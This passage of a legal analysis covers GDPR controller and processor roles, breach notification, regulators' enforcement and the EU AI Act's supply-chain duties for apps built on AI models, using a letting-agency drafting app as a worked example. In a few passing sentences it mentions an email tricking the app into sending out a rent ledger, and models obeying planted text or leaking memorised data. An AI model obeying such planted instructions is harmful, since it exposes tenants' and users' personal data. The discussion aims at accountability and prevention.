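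The ICO is still gathering evidence. In January 2026, it listed the roles of controller and processor among the issues raised by AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. In October, it asked companies how they deal with these and other issues, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The ICO will use the answers to develop the code, which it had not published by 13 November, when it released a report on AI in online advertising. That report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), advises organisations to get evidence of each supplier's responsibilities and controls, and not to rely only on labels or promises in a contract.

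EU guidance has no equivalent of the ICO's expectation of joint control for closed-access models. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft published for consultation in July 2026, calls for a case-by-case analysis of who is controller, joint controller or processor, but it covers only the collection of training data from the web. It would help to classify a company that OpenAI hired to gather web pages, but it doesn't settle OpenAI's role when a builder sends it a prompt.

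Duhs, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, argues that EU courts and regulators increasingly treat companies as controllers to protect people's rights. She points to *Google Spain*, in which Google argued that it did not know about the personal data on the pages its search engine found. The Court still treated it as a controller, partly because the search engine made people's data much easier to find. She also cites *IAB Europe*, a 2024 case in which an advertising body that wrote rules for other companies' use of data was a joint controller with them, whether or not it had access to the data.

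Neither case fits an API exactly. Google chose to collect and index web pages, while OpenAI receives the tenant's name only because a customer sends it. The advertising body's rules specifically covered how its members recorded and shared people's consent choices, whereas a model provider that only forbids illegal uses has much less influence over a customer's data. *IAB Europe* would be a closer match if the provider required every builder to collect particular personal details and share them in a set way.

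### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Controller and processor roles apply only to personal data, so a company that holds a model needs to know whether the weights count as personal data. If they do, just storing or publishing the model may be processing. This affects builders who download an open-weight model more than those who use an API, because downloading gives them their own copy.

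The ICO considers that models trained on personal data are "not just abstract code" but carry "imprints" of those data. It advises a company that sells copies of its model to check whether anyone could identify people from it. CIPL questions in passing whether a model can contain personal data at all. The case for doubt is that the weights have no entry for any particular person and only help to predict the next token. But models can memorise personal data, and a person whose phone number appears on the screen is exposed however the model stored it.

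The EDPB took a position between these views in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a journal note on the Opinion, explains that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To be anonymous, the model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training material, and only an insignificant chance that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The regulator must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

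The Opinion does not itself bind companies. But national regulators must take "utmost account" of it in individual cases, according to an EDPB presentation (2025), and a disagreement could lead to a binding decision. UK regulators don't have to follow it. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, reports that the ICO published its own expectations for developers in October 2026, including on models and personal data. Jameson finds that UK and EU guidance broadly aligns but differs in practical detail.

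A builder may also have to ask whether the model's developer broke the law during training. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* sets out how the Opinion deals with this:

- If the model still contains unlawfully processed personal data and the developer itself puts the model to use, the earlier violation may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the purposes.
- If another controller puts that model to use, it should carry out an appropriate assessment of how the developer made it.
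- If the developer broke the law in training but then made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation. It still applies to any new personal data that users enter.

The assessment mainly checks the training data and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) adds that regulators may expect more detail where the model poses greater risks to the people whose data went into it. The controller can't simply rely on the developer's declaration that the model meets the EU AI Act, though regulators will take the declaration into account.

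A small software firm can't audit the training data of a large model, but it can ask where the developer got the data and how the developer tested for memorised information, search for rulings against the developer, and record what it finds. If the firm builds a therapy chatbot on a model known to repeat people's medical details, a one-line note that the model is popular would be an inadequate assessment. The check matters because regulators can impose fines, temporarily restrict processing or order the deletion of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

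The dispute over whether a model's weights are personal data matters little for most leaks. The letting agency's saved chats are personal data either way, and so is a model-written letter that names a real tenant. The status of the weights matters mainly when someone extracts a stranger's data from a model, or when a company has to decide whether it may publish or keep the model.

### An assistant built for friends

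Some builders fall outside the GDPR. Article 2(2)(c) excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". According to the GDPR's introduction, such an activity has no connection to professional or commercial work. Even a small company can't use this exemption.

Suppose someone makes an assistant to plan a holiday with six friends and uploads a list of their birthdays and food allergies. If only the group can use it, the GDPR's household exemption probably applies, and the builder doesn't need a privacy notice or a contract with each friend. The health information in the list doesn't change this. But the exemption covers only the builder's personal activity. The model provider still has its own duties, because the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for such activity.

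The exemption is narrower than many hobbyists would expect. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden wrote about her colleagues on a personal website, and the Court held that this was not a household activity because an indefinite number of people could read it. In *Ryneš* (2014), a home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. If the holiday planner becomes a public GPT with the list still in its knowledge file, the builder is in much the same position as the church volunteer. Charging for access would also connect the GPT to commercial work.

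A private assistant is harder to classify once friends start using it for their jobs. If one of them works at the letting agency and pastes in a tenant's arrears, the use is clearly professional. The agency may be the controller, and the hobbyist, whose server now stores the tenant's data, could be a processor without having agreed to it. A court might still treat the hobbyist's own part as personal if the friend did this without permission. The hobbyist's safest option is to keep no chat history, or at least to tell friends not to use the assistant for work and to delete anything they enter by mistake.

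## Reporting the breach and answering to regulators

A company's role determines whom it has to tell about a leak. Under Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept, the processor notifies the controller, which then notifies the regulator and, in serious cases, the people whose data leaked. The regulator may then ask who should have prevented the leak.

### Who has to tell whom

The GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it, but sets no deadline in hours for doing so. The processor must report the breach even if it thinks the leak is harmless, because judging the risk is the controller's job.

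The controller must report to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to report if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If it reports late, it must explain why. The controller gives the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and what it is doing about them. It can send these details in stages, so a company in Codeway's position could report an open database before it knew whether 18 million or 25 million users were affected.

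If the breach poses a high risk to people, the controller must also tell them about it in plain language. It doesn't have to if the data was encrypted and the thief has no key, or if the controller has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

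According to the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, a controller becomes "aware" of a breach when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly first. If a processor tells the controller about a breach, the 72-hour notification period normally starts then.

### A leak that a router discovers first

Suppose the drafting app sends its prompts through a router, and an intruder copies them from one of the companies that host the model. The letting agency is the controller, and the software firm, the router and the host are processors. The timeline below is invented.

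| Date and time | What happens | Duty at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 10:00 | Router confirms that an intruder copied prompts at one host | Router must pass on the news without undue delay |
| Thursday 5 November, 16:00 | Router emails the software firm's billing address, after its lawyers approve the wording | Firm has the notice, but nobody reads it |
| Monday 9 November, 09:00 | Firm opens the email and asks the router which requests went to that host | Firm must tell the agency without undue delay |
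| Wednesday 11 November, 15:00 | Router sends the list; firm finds letters about tenants and calls the agency | Agency's 72 hours begin |
| Saturday 14 November, 15:00 | Agency's 72 hours end | Agency must have reported to the ICO |

In the UK, weekends count towards the 72 hours allowed for reporting a breach. The agency can report on Saturday afternoon and still be on time, although the router's operator knew about the leak 12 days earlier.

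The first delay is at the router. Article 33 requires a processor to notify the controller, but the router doesn't know about the letting agency, so it can only tell its own customer. A regulator might consider three days of legal review an undue delay. The firm's complaint would be simpler if its contract with the router set a limit in hours, as Anthropic's contract does.

The unread email adds almost four days to the delay. Then the firm waits for the router's list before it calls the agency, because it doesn't want to alarm a customer over nothing. It should have called on Monday morning. The EDPB advises processors to notify promptly and send further information as they get it. The agency could have used those two days to work out which tenants to warn.

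The unread email would matter even more if the firm sold the app to consumers and was therefore the controller. If the firm counted as aware when the email arrived, its 72 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before anyone had opened the email. The firm could argue that it became aware only on Monday. A regulator might reply that a company handling personal data should check the address it gives its suppliers.

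None of these deadlines starts until somebody notices the leak, and the three breached hosts in the Dragos tests hadn't noticed theirs.

In this example the agency should report to the ICO. It should probably also warn the tenants, because someone who knows a tenant's name, address and arrears could pose convincingly as a debt collector. If the landlord whose discounted fee was in the same prompts is a company, these rules don't require the agency to notify it.

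### The proposed EU changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the controller's deadline from 72 to 96 hours as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It also proposed that controllers report to the regulator only if the risk to people is high, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) explains.

Neither change is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that it includes the 96-hour deadline. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Member states also want each country to run its own incident-reporting portal,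 whereas the Commission had proposed a single one for the whole EU.

The law firm White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make little difference to most companies, because a first report can only be very general. In the timeline above, an agency in Dublin would have until Sunday instead of Saturday to report, and the nine days before its reporting period began would be the same.

The higher threshold for reporting could matter more. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, keeps the duty to record every breach but removes the duty to report those without a high risk. A break-in at a shared host may expose a few prompts from each of several hundred apps. Each controller could reasonably judge its own share minor, and no regulator would then learn the full size of the leak. The draft asks the EDPB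 to prepare a list of high-risk circumstances, which could prevent this if it covers breaches at shared suppliers.

The proposal would not change the UK's rules, so a software firm with customers in both places might have to apply two reporting thresholds to the same leak.

### The security duty and the design duty

Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the available technology and its cost. Its examples include encryption and regular testing. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove the measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. That would be very hard to prove for an open database like Codeway's.

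The duty applies directly to processors. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, an IT supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million as a processor. Attackers had got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication and taken data about 79,404 people. The software firm in the letting example could be fined in the same way if it left its database open, even though the agency is the controller.

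Article 25 covers design and binds only controllers. They must build data protection into a system when they plan it and while they run it, and by default use only the data each purpose needs. The default settings must also keep personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual intervenes. Grok's guest chats, which anyone with the address could open, seem hard to reconcile with that rule. The ChatGPT users whose conversations appeared in search results had at least ticked a box, but a regulator could still ask whether it was clear enough.

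In the letting example, the design duty applies to the agency, which can't redesign the app. The software firm can, but the duty doesn't apply to it because it is a processor. The agency can only ask for changes or choose another product. A model provider that acts as a processor is in the same position as the firm.

Large companies get some of this scrutiny before launch. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how companies consult it voluntarily while they are still designing a product, and how it presses them to deal with significant risks before they release the product in Europe. A firm with five employees is unlikely to get the same attention before a leak.

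The maximum fine for violating Articles 25, 32, 33 or 34 of the GDPR is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK equivalent is £8.7 million or 2%.

### What a regulator asks a builder who trusted a supplier

"The provider promised not to keep the prompts" is a reasonable start to a defence, but a builder needs evidence to go with it. Article 28 allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and controllers must be able to show that they complied. A processor that brings in another company remains fully liable to the controller for that company's work. A regulator investigating the drafting app would probably ask the agency and the firm questions like these:

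- What personal data did the prompts contain, and did the model need it? The firm could have replaced tenants' names with codes and put them back when the letter returned.
- Which companies could receive a prompt on the day of the leak, and had the agency authorised them? A builder who lets a router choose freely may not know.
- What supported the promise about retention, apart from the supplier's website? An audit report would help, and so would a record that the firm had tested whether the privacy setting changed the route.
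- Who checked the settings when the firm changed models? Some newer Claude models come with 30 days' retention that older ones didn't have.

If the app can act on its own, the regulator would also ask about its permissions. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* describes the ICO's view that organisations can control what an AI agent may do and what information it can reach, and remain responsible for both. If a stranger used an email to trick the drafting app into sending out the rent ledger, the firm couldn't simply blame the model and would have to explain why an app that writes letters was able to send the whole ledger anywhere.

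How well a company answers a regulator's questions can determine whether it is fined. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines, open for consultation until November, that give national regulators five steps for deciding whether to impose a fine. The regulator first checks that the violation can lead to a fine, and then whether the violated rule binds the company under investigation. Third, it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Fourth, it weighs aggravating and mitigating factors, and a violation that isn't minor creates a strong presumption in favour of a fine. Finally, it considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

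Luxembourg's Administrative Court applied the requirement of fault in March 2026 when it annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon, PPC Land reported. The court agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR, but the regulator hadn't assessed whether the company had been negligent.

The EU Court of Justice held in the Lithuanian Covid app case that a regulator may also fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf. The regulator may not do so if the processor processed the data for its own purposes, broke the arrangements the controller set, or acted in a way the controller can't reasonably have agreed to. If a host ignores a zero-retention flag and keeps prompts for its own research, the builder has a good argument that the host alone should be responsible for the copies. The argument is weaker if the builder never set the flag.

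### Italy's fine and the judgment that annulled it

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Italian regulator, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press and temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, the best-known European fine over an AI chatbot, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

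The charges against OpenAI included failing to notify the Garante of the breach, training models without first identifying a legal basis, poor transparency and a lack of age checks. OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, so it was answering as both the app's operator and the model's developer.

OpenAI appealed, and a judge of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose main or only EU base is in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak. The Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened proceedings.

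The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete by then, and it sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge disagreed, citing a 2019 EDPB opinion, and held that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the change happens before a final decision. She added that jurisdiction has to be settled first and can't depend on whether a violation is complete or continuing, which is a question about the merits. Other national regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

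The judge therefore did not rule on OpenAI's other nine objections, including its challenge to the breach notification charge, so the judgment doesn't clear OpenAI of failing to report the leak. In July 2023, South Korea's regulator fined OpenAI for reporting the same leak late, but the fine was only 3.6 million won, about $3,000.

*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) sums up the European record in its title as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The count of one fine seems too low, because the Garante also fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. That case concerned Replika's legal basis, transparency and protection of children, not a leak.

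A small builder outside the EU can't use the one-stop shop unless it opens an EU office. If the UK software firm sold its app to consumers in ten EU countries and the database leaked, the firm would need to report to the ICO and, under the EDPB's guidelines, to the regulator in each EU country where affected people live. A large company with a Dublin office would normally file one EU report.

### Whom regulators pursue

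Regulators give most of their attention to the biggest AI companies, though much of it concerns training. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten model developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO picked 11 companies for supervision, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into Grok, which is still under way.

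The commitments cover clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. They are not fines, and the ICO is still monitoring whether the companies deliver. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the ICO's warning that it will intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm". The ICO also noted growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data from models, including passwords and API keys. Only the model developer can prevent that kind of leak, so it makes sense to press developers about it, but better safeguards in training would not have protected Codeway's users.

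It makes sense for a regulator to start with the developers, because supervising 11 of them can affect every app built on their models, and nobody could inspect hundreds of thousands of builders one by one. Regulators usually learn of builders after a leak, through the builder's own breach report, a complaint or the press. No regulator appears to have announced a fine against Codeway, 302.ai or Bondu for the leaks described earlier. But investigations take years, and the Advanced fine came more than two and a half years after the attack.

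When a regulator does act on a leak, it has to start with the company bound by the rule that was broken, usually the one that controlled the leaking system. If the leak came from a database the app's builder left open, that company is the builder. The regulator can act against the model provider if the provider's own logs leak or if it conceals what it does with customers' data.

### The Federal Trade Commission

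The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies mainly on a 1914 law that it can use against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

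These tests don't depend on who is a controller or processor. A builder that tells users their chats are private but leaves the database open has probably deceived them. Even without that promise, leaving the database open may be unfair, because users can't check it. A builder that copies "zero data retention" from a provider's website into its own privacy policy is making that promise to its users, and would have to answer for it if the provider kept the prompts.

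The FTC has acted against a company over its supplier's leak before. In 2014 it settled with GMR Transcription Services, which typed up audio recordings, including doctors' notes. A GMR contractor left the files on a server where a search engine could find them. The FTC charged that GMR hadn't required the contractor to protect the files adequately or checked that it did.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It can order the company to change its practices, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The FTC has no general rule requiring companies to report a breach within 72 hours, so it may first hear of a leak from the news.

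The FTC's current investigation of AI companies started amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies hadn't previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

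The FTC is using the demands to gather evidence and hasn't accused either company of a violation. The investigation is about the model providers' own safety incidents, not leaks from apps built on their models. But the requested marketing materials and privacy policies let the FTC compare what the companies promised with what they did. It would make the same comparison to examine whether a provider had broken a promise to an app builder about data retention.

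### California's rules for suppliers

California's main privacy law comes closest to the European roles. It applies to a "business", which decides why and how to use personal information, and a "service provider", which handles that information for the business under a written contract. The law covers only larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $26 million or those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households. Many small app builders fall below these limits but may still be service providers to a business that the law covers.

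The contract must limit the supplier to specific purposes and forbid it from selling the data. A supplier without a compliant contract isn't a service provider, so the business loses the protection it would get from using one. A service provider may use the data to improve the service it gives that business, but not to provide services to someone else. A model provider that trained one general model on every customer's prompts could have trouble staying within that limit.

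Suppose a large property manager in Los Angeles uses the drafting app, and the model provider secretly uses tenants' messages for its own marketing. The property manager isn't liable under the privacy law for that misuse if it shared the data lawfully and, at the time, neither knew nor had reason to believe that the provider intended to break the rules. Under the state's regulations, a business that never enforces its contract or uses its right to audit or test the provider may be unable to rely on this defence. After Dragos published its findings in November 2026, a business that kept sending prompts to a host known to ignore retention flags would also find it harder to claim it had no reason for suspicion.

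The defence covers a supplier's misuse of data but not the business's own failures, so the property manager still has to take reasonable security measures. In May 2025 the state's privacy regulator fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because an outside company's privacy tool on its website had failed to process opt-out requests for 40 days. The retailer had relied on the tool without checking that it worked.

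A separate California law governs breach notices and sets shorter deadlines for some suppliers than the GDPR does. A company that keeps data belonging to another business must tell that business immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, the data's owner has generally had 30 days to tell the people affected. But the law covers only certain combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number or medical information. Users of a therapy chatbot would be entitled to a notice if strangers copied their names and diagnoses, but a tenant would not be if the leak revealed only their name and three months' rent arrears.

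## Applying the EU AI Act's duties along the supply chain

The EU AI Act sets rules for AI products whether or not they handle personal data. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Some of the law's duties could help prevent a leak, and others create records that may show who was careless.

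Many of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The proposals to change breach reporting are separate and still under negotiation. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an EU law can be "in force" before regulators can enforce its duties. Each duty becomes enforceable on its "application" date, so a builder has to check each duty's date.

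### Roles under the Act

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, from AI systems, which are the products people use. A system combines a model with an interface, instructions and other parts. Whoever develops a general-purpose model or an AI system, such as an app, and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its provider. The provider of an app that contains a general-purpose model is also a "downstream provider".

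Suppose the letting agency is in Dublin. OpenAI is the model's provider, the software firm is the system's provider, and the agency is the deployer because it uses the app in its work. The software firm is still a provider under the Act if it is based in the UK, because the Act covers any company that puts a system on the EU market.

| Company or person | Role in the AI Act | Role in data protection law |
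|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, when it answers API prompts | Provider of a general-purpose model | Disputed |
| Software firm that sells the app to agencies | Provider of an AI system | Processor |
| Software firm that sells a similar app to consumers | Provider of an AI system | Controller |
| Letting agency | Deployer | Controller |
| Consumer who uses the app for private letters | None | Usually none |

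The AI Act assigns roles according to who supplied the product under its own name and who uses it, while data protection law assigns them according to who decides why and how to use the data. The software firm therefore becomes a controller when it sells to consumers, but its AI Act role stays the same. If it calls itself a "provider" in its AI Act paperwork, it isn't admitting to being a controller.

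Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. The software firm becomes a provider when it sells the drafting app under its own brand, even though OpenAI's model generates every letter. The agency could also become a provider if it hired a freelancer to build the app and put the agency's name on it, because the Act also covers systems a company puts into service for its own use.

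A hobbyist who shares a holiday-planning app with six friends is probably not a provider, because putting a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying a free app that advertises someone's business could count as commercial activity.

### What model providers must tell builders

The software firm didn't train the model and can't inspect how OpenAI trained it. Article 53(1)(b), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, therefore requires the model's provider to give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. The provider must keep it up to date and supply it without waiting for a request.

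artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* gives the minimum contents, starting with a general description of the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, builders should learn:

- what tasks the model is for and what uses its provider allows;
- its architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output;
- what instructions, infrastructure and tools they need to integrate it;
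- what kinds of data the provider used for training and testing, where the data came from and how the provider selected it.

The firm has to find out from the API terms and the data processing addendum how long the provider keeps prompts, who may read them and which companies host the model. The items above don't cover these facts, which concern the service around the model.

The model's "limitations" are likely to be the most useful part of the documentation for someone investigating a leak. If OpenAI knows that a model often repeats its instructions or obeys text planted in an email, it would have to tell builders this to give them a good understanding of the model. But the duty doesn't override trade secret protection, so a provider may be able to withhold some details. Only companies that integrate the model have a right to the documentation, so the letting agency would have to ask the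 software firm what it contains.

Providers of some open-source models don't have to supply this documentation. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. An open-weight model whose licence restricts who may use it would not qualify. The Commission adds that providers can't charge for the model. The exemption doesn't apply to providers of models with systemic risk.

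Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Security for models with systemic risk

A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its training used fewer. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

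The security duty mainly protects the model itself. The Commission says its purpose is to prevent theft, misuse or widespread consequences of a malfunction. If an intruder copied the letting agency's prompts from a provider's abuse log but never accessed the weights, the provider might have met its duty under Article 55 and still have broken the GDPR's security rule. In practice, the same defences may protect both the weights and the prompts.

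Article 55 also doesn't normally cover a company that only hosts someone else's model, because hosting alone doesn't normally make it the model's provider. A host like those Dragos found breached wouldn't have had the duty merely because it ran a powerful model. The duty doesn't cover the builder's database either.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

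### When a modified model gets a new provider

Builders often fine-tune a model, for example by training it on an agency's old letters so that it copies their style. The model can then memorise tenants' names from those letters. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) classes fine-tuners separately from model providers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate role for fine-tuners, so the Commission had to decide when one becomes a model provider.

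The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is about 2.1 × 10^24. If the software firm trains all the parameters of that model on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, one pass takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations. The firm would have to do about 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

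A company that did exceed it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't binding and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The threshold applies only to the model. A builder who does no training can still take on much heavier duties by turning a general assistant into a high-risk system.

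### Taking over a provider's duties

A system is high-risk if it serves certain purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Some AI systems in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, are also high-risk, under Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, secure it and check that it complies before putting it on the market.

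Article 25 deals with systems that pass through several companies' hands. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes over the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of some other system so that it becomes high-risk.

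An employer could meet the last condition by setting up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, configuring a general-purpose model this way may be enough. The employer could therefore take on duties it expected its software supplier to have because a personnel manager wrote a page of instructions.

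The company that first supplied the assistant then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider comply. Under the 2026 amendments, the first provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. For example, it would have to disclose any way it knew of to make the assistant show one applicant's CV to another.

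The original provider doesn't have to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one if it clearly specified that nobody should do so. A sentence in the terms of service may not be clear enough. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't use a blanket ban to keep its own system out of the high-risk category if its manuals, API examples or marketing make high-risk uses foreseeable. It must exclude those uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. That advice is about classification, but a regulator could reasonably apply the same standard to the duty to cooperate.

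### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text names AI models as well as tools, services and components. A recruitment app might need agreements with OpenAI for the model, with a router and with the maker of a tool that reads CVs.

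Article 25 exempts suppliers of tools and components released publicly under a free and open-source licence from the written agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore be exempt from supplying documentation under Article 53 and still need a written agreement under Article 25. It is hard to see how a developer who posted the weights online and doesn't know who downloaded them could make such an agreement.

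Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a way around this problem. Suppliers would owe this help only if they have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. They would then get the information they need through contracts with their own suppliers. Schnurr argues that a provider can't sign agreements with companies it can't identify, and that a wider duty could impose high-risk rules on ordinary web services whose owners don't know that an AI agent is using them.

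This would be more practical, but it would leave a gap in responsibility for leaks. If a recruitment app sent CVs through a router to a careless host, the host would owe the app's provider nothing directly. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address what companies further up the chain owe each other, and recommends more guidance. The provider would depend on the router having a good contract with the host, and in the Dragos tests at least one router was quietly forwarding traffic to a marketplace. The proposal is not law. It appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, a large supplier of AI services that would benefit from a narrow duty, although Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper.

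Schnurr also suggests limits on what a provider can demand. A request should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and the provider should be able to ask for more when the supplier's part affects the system's risks more. On that basis, the recruitment app's provider could ask OpenAI how well its model resists prompt injection, but might not get a full list of unfixed weaknesses. Schnurr would let suppliers send such sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, though Article 25(4) doesn't provide for this.

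The European Commission has been preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to its list of planned guidance. Until it settles these points, companies will have to decide for themselves how much to put in the agreement.

The 2026 amendments also allow fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to sign an agreement. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies. The new provision refers to "providers and operators". The maker of a simple CV-reading tool may be neither, because the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention component suppliers, so it is uncertain whether that company could be fined.

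The amendments postponed all of Article 25, which is in Chapter III, Section 3, along with nearly everything else in the first three sections of that chapter, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The takeover rule, the duty to cooperate and the requirement for a written agreement will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Until then, a model provider that refuses to sign such an agreement doesn't break Article 25. Articles 53 and 55 are in another chapter, and their dates didn't change.

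### A shop's support assistant

Suppose an online shoe shop in Lyon buys a support assistant from a software firm, which built it on an OpenAI model. Customers type in their names, addresses and reasons for returning shoes. The assistant isn't high-risk, because answering customers' questions about returns isn't one of the purposes listed in Annex III.

Since 2 August 2026, the firm has had to design the assistant so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to Paul Weiss, the Commission's guidelines suggest that a notice buried in the terms and conditions won't be enough. The firm must also mark generated text in a way that software can detect. If the assistant was on the market before 2 August, the deadline for marking was 2 December 2026.

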